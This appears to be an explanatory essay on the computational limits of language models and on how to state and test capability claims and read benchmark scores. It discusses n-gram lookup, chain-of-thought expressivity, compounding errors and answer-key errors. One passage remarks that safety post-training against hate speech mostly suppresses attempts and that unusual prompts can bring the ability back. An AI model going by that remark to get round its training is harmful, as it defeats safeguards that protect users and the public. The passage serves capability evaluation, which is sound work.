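Lookup works better than one might expect. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the largest n-gram model yet, with five trillion tokens of text. An ordinary 5-gram model uses only the last four tokens. Infini-gram finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in its data and counts what came next there. Liu and colleagues tested it on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of data after removing texts that overlapped with the test. It predicted 47 percent of the tokens correctly, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens,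 it was right more than three quarters of the time. It was good at finishing a long word like "hippopotamus" or a stock phrase, but poor at starting a name, which usually requires knowing a fact.

This shows how predictable human text is. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared lookup with the predictions of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each lookup rule uses up to seven preceding tokens. For each of these, it can require that exact token, skip it or accept any token in its place. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same next token 79 percent of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and 68 percent of the time on Wikipedia.

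Nguyen chose among hundreds of rules for each token after seeing what the model had predicted, so the 79 percent figure does not mean that the models were 79 percent lookup. A single procedure fixed in advance, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model on only 56.7 percent of tokens in the stories. The rules don't explain which of them will fit next, and Nguyen says that they describe predictions without explaining them. The models were also small, with 160 million weights for the stories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia. Nguyen expects the best models to go well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

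Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how well three facts about a word predict the probability a model gives it, and how this changes during training. The facts were how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the words before it. The study used more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. At an early peak, the three facts accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then got worse, most of all for the largest models, which began to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks at the same stage. After the first moments of training, the three facts always accounted for at least half of the variation.

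The models learned simple word statistics and kept using them, or at least kept behaving consistently with them. But as the largest models got better at benchmark tasks, the statistics explained less of what they did. Michaelov and colleagues think these models had begun to use more complex cues, although their method can't identify those cues.

A lookup program could match correct answers on nearly every token and still perform a task badly, because a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right. In an invented example, a correct solution has 200 tokens. Grammar and the earlier text determine 190 of them, and the other 10 are real decisions. The program gets all 190 easy tokens right and each decision right one time in ten. On average it agrees with the solution on 95.5 percent of tokens, but it produces the whole solution only about once in ten billion attempts.

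Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. When they mixed infini-gram's probabilities with those of ordinary language models, the mixture was much better at predicting human text than the models alone. Yet preliminary experiments suggested that it might generate worse text. Infini-gram occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the model then went off topic.

### What a model can compute before and after it writes

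A more serious argument for a limit is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer below before it can start. A longer text therefore adds more parallel work but no more consecutive steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits made of "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only moderately.

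A person can follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps by remembering only its current position and updating it after each swap. A circuit of fixed depth probably can't do this for lists of every length, but that result depends on an unproved conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still lists a much larger question as open, whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

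This limit is real, but it applies to lists of unlimited length, and a model with many layers may well follow the ball through a short list. It also assumes that the model writes nothing before it answers. If the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, each step is easy, and the last line contains the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this kind of chain of thought helps a transformer, depending on its length. The "cannot" entries below assume that the usual conjectures are true.

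| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so it cannot follow the ball through lists of every length |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more. It still cannot tell whether a route connects two points in every network of one-way streets |
| A fixed multiple of *n* | Any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
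| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | All problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that longer chains help by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite list of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. For each step the machine takes, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

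The transformer never writes out the tape, so it must compute which symbol is under the head. It adds up all the recorded moves to get the head's position, then finds the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol the head wrote. For example, if the head starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left, it is on square 1, and the transformer retrieves the symbol the head wrote on its previous visit there.

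Proofs like this one describe idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume numbers that become more precise as the text grows and a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. They also think running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved a similar result for transformers with standard attention and rounded numbers like those in real models. Their proof requires the model to get slightly larger as the computation gets longer.

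A transformer may fail to learn something that some setting of its weights would let it do. In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search procedure. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the text exceeded a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but having them compute with more precise numbers made almost no difference.

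The theorem behind the one-pass limit covers only immediate answers, so anyone who cites it against a deployed model has to check whether the model writes anything before it answers.

### Universal computation without any training

The strongest results of this kind sound favorable to language models. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that an existing language model can run any program, given enough memory. Computer scientists call such a system universal, or Turing-complete.

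The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer that follows rules for changing a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "*ab* gives *c*", the string *abd* becomes *bdc*. One Lag system, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, can run any program.

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, checking that it applies each of the 1,857 rules correctly is enough to show that it can carry out any computation, because it can do so by applying those rules repeatedly. Lewandowski and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that would make a version of Llama 4, a Meta model with public weights, follow the rules. With the prompt they found, the model applied all 1,857 correctly at temperature zero.

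They then did the same with untrained models, whose weights were still random. Such a model cannot follow instructions in English, so they gave it a codebook made of two small networks. One translated each symbol of the Lag system into an input for the model, and the other translated the output back. They trained only these two networks. When the model was large enough, the combination carried out all 1,857 rules.

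The trained codebook is partly responsible for the random model's success. It translates symbols one at a time, so it can't apply a rule about a pair of symbols by itself, and the random model has to combine the two codes. But the training selected codes for which this random combination happens to give the right result. The model mixes its inputs in a complicated way, and the information about which rules to follow comes from outside the model. The proof for Llama 4 doesn't need a trained codebook, although the search for its prompt also used feedback about the rules it had got wrong.

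Both proofs also require memory that can grow without limit. A model that has only its context window has a finite number of states, like the toy model with 14. At temperature zero it must eventually stop or loop, as the digits 1, 0, 0 did. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this by having a surrounding program store the whole string and show the model one part at a time. One theorem therefore covers a model with a fixed window, which is a finite Markov chain, and the other covers the same model with endlessly growing memory, which is a universal computer. Real computers also have finite memory, but we call them general-purpose because they usually have enough for the job.

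Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that when language models fail published tests, the cause can't be an inherent limit on what they can compute. They propose talking instead about programmability, meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the behaviour you want. The distinction is useful, but nearly everything we wanted to know becomes a question about programmability. Suppose a model keeps missing errors in contracts. If a program could find the errors, universality guarantees that some prompt would make the model run that program, given enough memory and time. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the prompt, and writing it might require already knowing how to find the errors.

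The random models are as universal as Llama 4, but they cannot answer a question about anything, so something other than universality must make Llama 4 useful. We learn little about what a model can do from the label "Turing-complete" or the label "Markov chain".

### Do errors add up?

If the argument from compounding errors were sound, the way models write would severely limit what they can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is one of its best-known proponents. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability *e*. The chance that it gets through *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.001, this is 37 percent for 1,000 steps and about 0.005 percent for 10,000. Long tasks would be practically impossible unless the error rate were extremely low.

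*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states that the formula holds when there is exactly one correct answer and the model has about the same chance of a wrong token at every position. A single wrong token then makes the whole answer permanently wrong. Copying out a long password fits these conditions reasonably well, but in an essay or a proof, many wordings are equally good, and a writer who notices a mistake can go back and fix it.

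The result changes if the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose it still makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, but whenever its text contains an uncorrected mistake, it has a 10 percent chance of repairing it at the next step. This is a Markov chain with two states, "fine" and "wrong". In the long run it is "fine" 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) of the time, or about 99 percent. The chance that the text is "fine" is practically the same after a million steps as after a thousand.

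The 10 percent is invented, and the assumption that errors are permanent is false, because models can correct their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion weights and let them continue. All of the models corrected some of the errors, even those whose developers had not advertised training for it. One model wrote that it wanted to double-check because it might have made a mistake. But the planted errors still made every model except DeepSeek-R1 noticeably less accurate.

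Errors can also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model of this. If every step is equally hard, the error rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the rate without earlier mistakes and *c* measures how strongly each earlier mistake raises the chance of another. With *q* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.002, the rate rises to about 0.007 by step 1,000, which is worse than LeCun's argument assumes. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, so it shows only what could happen. Whether long outputs get better or worse depends on whether repairs outweigh the additional errors, which can differ between models and tasks.

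Another objection is that mistakes don't occur evenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a small number of key tokens from the rest, which grammar and context make almost certain. This unevenness doesn't raise the chance of a perfect answer if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with an error rate of 5 percent, and the others are always right. The average error rate is still 0.001, and the chance of a perfect answer is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, almost the same as LeCun's formula gives.

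If the model writes a longer answer, using 2,000 tokens to explain the same 20 decisions, its chance of being right is still 36 percent, but the formula that assumes every token has the same error rate gives 13.5 percent. A task gets harder when it requires more decisions, and a longer answer doesn't always contain more of them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that even a model that never detects its own mistakes can be part of a system that does. Another program, such as Lean in mathematics, can check each step and send the model back when a step is wrong. The compounding argument is strongest for long tasks in which neither the model nor anything around it can detect a wrong step.

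### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument misses a deeper problem. The argument assumes that training has produced a model that is nearly always right about the next token, and they looked for a simple task in which training doesn't do this.

In this task, several paths of equal length lead away from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from start to goal. Suppose the links are 2→7, 5→8, 8→3 and 5→2, the start is 5 and the goal is 7. The answer is 5, 2, 7. The only difficult step is the first, where the model has to choose between 8 and 2. Working backwards makes this choice easy, because only one link leads to 7, and it comes from 2.

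Next-token training normally gives the model the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When the model has to predict 7, its input already includes the 2, so it only has to find the link that starts with 2. It can learn to do this for every point after the first without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to find the right path only from the first step, and one token per example turns out to be too little.

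The models learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new examples of the same kind, they were right about 50 percent of the time with two paths and 20 percent with five, no better than picking a path at random. The result was the same for transformers, for Mamba (a different type of network), and for a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. To confirm the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first step. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

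The models learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. In another variant, they had to predict the whole answer without seeing any of it during training. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn the training examples. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduces the original failure with two paths of five points each and reports that transformers learn the task when they have to predict several future tokens at once.

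The failure is therefore real, and it comes from training. Any set of probabilities over whole texts can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so predicting one token at a time doesn't by itself prevent a model from giving the right answer. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) fairly describes the task as a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning, since somebody constructed it to make the method fail. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that similar failures affect more natural tasks, such as writing a story whose opening conflict depends on a backstory that comes later.

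In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund confirmed that a small transformer fails the original task even when the graph has only nine points. But several small changes made the task learnable, such as hiding some tokens of the correct answer during training, or replacing them with random ones, so that the model could no longer rely on the previous token. Listing the links of each path in order, though still mixed with those of other paths, also worked. The model stayed the same and still learned to predict the next token. These solutions worked less well as the graphs grew, so the dispute about larger planning problems remains open.

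Current assistants also differ from these small models in that they can work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the star task, a model could first write down the path backwards from the goal and then copy it out in the right order, which turns the one hard step into several easy ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result doesn't contradict proofs that models can learn difficult tasks when the training text includes the intermediate steps.

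Developers also train assistants by reinforcement learning, which does not show the model the correct answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) examines this kind of training on a related task. The model receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. The kind of transformer studied cannot do this in a single step, but a reward that depends only on the final token can lead it to follow the chain link by link if the training examples are suitable.

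## State the capability so that it can be tested

Mathematics doesn't answer most of the questions people have about a particular model, such as whether it can find errors in a contract. A test could answer that question, but "can" is vague. It might mean that the model once found an error, that it usually finds them, or that it would find them with a better prompt. Unless the tester chooses one of these meanings beforehand, anyone who dislikes the result can dismiss it by switching to another.

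### What "can" means

Philosophers have long explained ability by saying that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition. Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any such definition and illustrate them with the example of Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

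The definition has to require reliability. If Kevin looks at one vase and correctly calls it a forgery, he may just be lucky. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. By luck, it could produce any answer that a language model has ever given, though with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can answer questions, so a single success isn't enough.

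Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, use two terms from educational testing that help show how much evidence is enough. The slip probability is the chance that someone who has the skill gets a question wrong, and the guess probability is the chance that someone without it gets the question right. Suppose these are 10 and 25 percent on a test with four options per question. One correct answer is weak evidence of the skill, because a guesser gets a question right a quarter of the time. But on 20 questions, a skilled test taker gets about 18 right and a guesser about 5.

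The definition also has to separate competence from performance. Kevin may misjudge vases in a dark room, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the capability. Some people have used the same distinction to argue that language models capture how people use language but not the competence behind it. Millière (2024) suggests in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this conclusion may be premature. His paper is about what models can teach linguists about human language, which we don't need to know to test a model on contracts.

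Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, if the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give two similar cases for a model. In one, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. In the other, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to write 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

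### When a model counts as trying

The word "try" seems to require intentions, but Harding and Sharadin use it in a thinner sense. A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. To check this, a tester changes the input in two ways. A change that matters to the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should leave it the same. For the three prompts above, we would expect these results:

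| Prompt | Answer if 23 becomes 24 | Answer if "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

A model can attempt a task and still fail. For example, a model that added each column but never carried would give 52 as the answer to 27 + 35, which would count as a failed attempt at addition.

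Harding and Sharadin's test procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts and counts the successes among the rest. Suppose a model receives 100 contracts, refuses to review 40 of them, and finds the error in 57 of the other 60. It succeeded on 57 percent of the contracts and on 95 percent of its attempts. A lawyer who wants to use the model cares about the first figure, but the second is closer to what the model is able to do, unless it refused the hardest contracts. Harding and Sharadin warn against general claims about a model that attempts only a narrow range of cases.

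Counting attempts separately from successes also shows why a change to a model or its prompt affects the score. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They think post-training against hate speech mostly reduces attempts and leaves the ability in place, so an unusual prompt can bring it out again.

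### Objections to the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reviews objections to the conditional analysis as an account of people's abilities. One is that a good golfer may miss an easy putt even though she is able to make such putts. Requiring reliable success rather than success every time answers this objection.

Keith Lehrer's example is harder to answer. He imagines having a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it reminds him of blood. He would succeed in taking a piece if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say he can take one. Harding and Sharadin admit that a similar problem would arise for a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It might still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that training had removed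 the ability.

They mention a possible fix, which is to count only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real chance of producing. The encyclopedia describes the original version of this fix as incomplete because it doesn't explain what makes an action available to a person. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting how often the model attempts the task and how often its attempts succeed.

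The encyclopedia also uses the word "ability" only for agents, and language models may not be agents. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether they are, and note that people already talk about what enzymes and particle detectors are able to do.

The test for trying may not work for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. If two explanations predict the same outputs under all conditions, no test of behaviour can distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin think this is plausibly true of "genuine" understanding and mere sensitivity to word statistics.

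A more serious weakness is that, under this definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds under some set of conditions, including prompts and surrounding programs. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that, with the right prompt and enough memory, Llama 4 can run any program. If every possible prompt and surrounding program counted, Llama 4 would have the capabilities of every computer program ever written. To avoid this, the tester has to say in advance which conditions may vary. When Harding and Sharadin discuss models in use, they do this for a commercial chatbot on the web. They would let only the prompt vary, because users can't change anything else.

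Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think a capability is better described by a curve than by a yes or no. We learn how fragile a glass is by finding the force that breaks it. In the same way, they would measure arithmetic by varying the number of digits, steps and carries and recording how the chance of a correct answer changes. These invented results show what an average can hide:

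| | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

You could rely on model A for six-digit sums but not on model B for anything. Voudouris and colleagues insist that testers define difficulty by features of the task before they run the test, because otherwise "hard" only means that models failed. Defining difficulty this way is easy for addition, but they concede that researchers don't yet know which features make mathematical problems in general hard for language models.

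### What to decide before the test

A claim about a capability that doesn't say how testers tried to bring it out is really a claim about one test configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it. To make a claim testable, you have to answer seven questions:

- Which system is it about? "ChatGPT" covers many models, so the claim needs a version and a date.
- Which tools and prompts may the system use? Giving two models the same prompt looks fair, but the wording may suit one better than the other. Harding and Sharadin would use the best prompt for each.
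- How many attempts does it get, and who or what picks the best one?
- How much computing may it use? *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that gave models larger token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. It still calls the results a conservative lower bound, because more elaborate search methods might do better.
- What range of tasks does the claim cover? *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way to write this down: model *f* behaves like function *g* on a stated set of inputs *A*. "Adds whole numbers of up to six digits" names such a set, and "does arithmetic" doesn't.
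- What success rate is high enough? An error rate of 5 percent may be fine for suggesting titles and unacceptable for calculating doses of medicine.
- Which people is it compared with? As the bar exam showed, the same score can rank in the top tenth of one group and below the middle of another.

### How repeated attempts change the claim

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 89 percent.

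| Tries | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |

The 89 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is useful only if there is a way to identify one. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can reject nine wrong proofs and keep the correct one. But a lawyer who picks at random from ten different reports on a contract still has only a 20 percent chance of getting a correct one.

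Allowing more tries also raises the score from guessing. On a question with four options, a program that picks at random has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Anyone who reports a score for ten tries should also report what guessing would score in ten.

People who say that a model cannot do something also need to test it enough times. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail a single attempt 80 percent of the time. Even ten failures in a row would not rule out a 20 percent success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in nine.

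An average of 20 percent can also come from two different kinds of model. One has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given try, so after ten tries at each it will have solved about 89 of them at least once. The other always solves the same 20 problems and never the rest, so after ten tries it will still have solved only 20. To tell them apart, the tester has to record the results for each problem separately.

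Jo and Wilson's account of errors suggests why a model might keep failing on the same problems. The simplest theory of human testing treats a score as a true score plus random error, and the random error averages out over many tests. For language models, they add other terms:

score = true score + effect of wording + effect of sampling settings + effect of context + random error

Repeating a question with the same wording, settings and context averages out only random error. A misleading phrase can cause the same mistake every time, so a tester may learn more by wording the question ten different ways than by asking it ten times in the same words.

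### The bare model or the deployed system

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. We can call this function the bare model, whether or not it has had post-training. They treat the sampling settings, prompts and filters as conditions of the test. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around the model a harness. The harness builds prompts, calls tools, tracks the work so far and reruns the model until the task is done.

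If you are deciding whether to use a product, you need a claim about the deployed system, because a bare model can't search the web or run code, and customers never use it alone. That claim can also cover the conditions in which the system is used. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could do good work for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised. The auctioneer can rely on him until an unfamiliar vase arrives.

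A claim about the bare model is more useful when somebody might put the same weights into a different system. Suppose a system's filter blocks every harmful answer its model produces. The model can still produce those answers, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. Voudouris and colleagues compare such a model to a fragile glass in a protective box. They would always test the system people use, and would examine the underlying model more thoroughly when safety is at stake.

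The bare model is harder to test because it needs some harness to produce text. If it succeeds in one harness and fails in another, the failure may be due to the harness. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same in all tests as part of the model, and a model with especially complex code around it as a new model. By that rule, a success that depends on an elaborate harness belongs to the model and harness together. To make a claim about the weights alone, a tester should try them in several harnesses and report each result.

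### Two labels turned into claims

The claims "it cannot reason" and "it is PhD-level" become testable once somebody answers all seven questions. The answers below are invented examples, and others would be just as legitimate.

| | "It cannot reason" | "It is PhD-level" |
|---|---|---|
| System | One named model, with post-training | One named assistant, as subscribers get it on a given day |
| Tools and prompts | No tools; five wordings chosen in advance | Web search and code; a journal's instructions to reviewers |
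| Attempts | One per puzzle with each wording | One per manuscript |
| Computing budget | 50,000 tokens per attempt | $50 per manuscript |
| Tasks | 200 new scheduling puzzles that take 10 to 20 steps, each depending on the last | 400 unpublished chemistry manuscripts, half of them with one planted error |
| Success rate claimed | Below 50 percent with every wording | At most ten points below the chemists' rate |
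| People | Adults without special training, to confirm that most people can solve the puzzles | 40 chemists with doctorates, who have the same tools and review ten manuscripts each |
| Result that would refute it | Clearly more than 50 percent with any one wording | A rate clearly more than ten points below the chemists' |

The claim that the model cannot reason covers all five wordings, so reliable success with any one of them refutes it. With 200 puzzles, chance can move a score by about 7 points in either direction, so 52 percent would not be clear evidence of success. The best of five scores is also partly luck, so if one wording reaches 60 percent, the tester should try it again on new puzzles.

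Half the manuscripts in the chemistry test have no planted error, so a system can't score well by reporting an error in every manuscript without checking anything. Reviewers get credit for a manuscript only if they identify the planted error or correctly report that there is none. The tester can also apply Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. The system should stop reporting the planted error if the tester corrects it, and should keep the same verdict if the tester changes only the title.

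Someone who says that models cannot reason may object that solving scheduling puzzles isn't real reasoning. This objection concerns the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures, and they should raise it before the test.

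## Read a benchmark score

Most people who need to know what a model can do won't design their own test. They have to work out what they can conclude from a percentage on someone else's benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a benchmark of theoretical physics calculations.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built the *TheoPhysEval* benchmark by asking physicists for unpublished problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. Many contributors wrote their problems by changing a calculation from one of their own papers. One problem is to redo a published black-hole calculation in four-dimensional spacetime instead of five, which took a co-author of the original paper about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code but got no hints, solved 49 of the 50 problems at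 an average cost of less than $3 each.

### How far chance can move a score

The 50 problems are a sample of the many similar calculations that physicists might need. Astra's success rate on all of them could be higher or lower than 98 percent, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. For successes out of a fixed number of tries, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

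Here *p* is the observed share (0.98), *n* is the number of problems (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.9457 ± 0.0507, or about 90 to 99.6 percent. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 94 to 102 percent, but a score can't exceed 100 percent. If Astra had solved 490 problems out of 500, its score would still be 98 percent, but the interval would shrink to 96.4 to 98.9 percent.

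Chandra and colleagues tested five agents, each a model in a harness. Every agent did the whole benchmark once with web access and once without. The intervals below are for the runs with web access.

| Agent's model | Solved with web access | 95% interval | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 90–99.6% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 81–97% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 54–79% | 31 |
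| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 40–67% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 29–56% | 26 |

Astra and Opus attempted the same problems, so comparing their results on each one helps show whether Astra is better. With web access, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either agent, and all three would favour the same agent one time in four (2 × 0.5³), so this result is weak evidence of a difference. Gemini missed 15 problems that Astra solved and solved none that Astra missed, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times.

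These calculations treat every problem as a separate trial, but some of the problems build on each other. GLM did worse with web access largely because it made a sign error early in a linked set of problems and carried it through the rest. Mistakes like this make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. The interval also doesn't account for the way the problems were chosen. The organisers invited physicists they knew, and some fields produce checkable calculations more easily than others.

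Another run of the same agent can give different results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, so together they solved eight. One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's own harness, which may explain part of the difference.

### Errors in the answer key

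Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had missed several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

This kind of rechecking tends to raise scores, because people look more closely at answers marked wrong than at answers marked right. The effect is probably small here, because the answers are mostly long numbers, and an expert and a model would rarely get the same one by making different mistakes. The one problem Astra missed, which no agent solved, asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution plays on the terms in the question.

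In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six other physics benchmarks. The auditors separated three causes of a lost point: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official solution was faulty. They reviewed 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public exercises and found the model wrong in only four. One automatic grader had rejected *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal.

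The other three benchmarks consist of original questions written by experts. The largest correction among them was on CritPt, a set of research-style problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3 percent on 70 problems. The auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of these and graded new answers against them. Sol scored 82.6 percent on those 56 before the auditors changed the wording of any question. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent overall, about twice the published figure. After the auditors repaired some questions and dropped two, its score was 87.5 percent.

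After the audit, Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Sol had averaged about 95 correct answers on the original set. If it had always missed the 86 dropped questions, removing them alone would have raised its score to 82 percent. Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but the auditors reviewed only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in earlier runs, so faulty questions it had "passed" could have stayed in. The new score describes only the 116 remaining questions, and the 31-point rise doesn't measure how much better Sol is than people thought.

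Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 percent of the collection, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

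Errors like these can look like a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published before the correction, pooled the results of many runs to see how many problems any model could solve. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Results level off like this when the remaining problems are too hard, but also when their official answers are wrong.

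### How the scoring rule shapes the picture

Suppose a task asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is correct. If the model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
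| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

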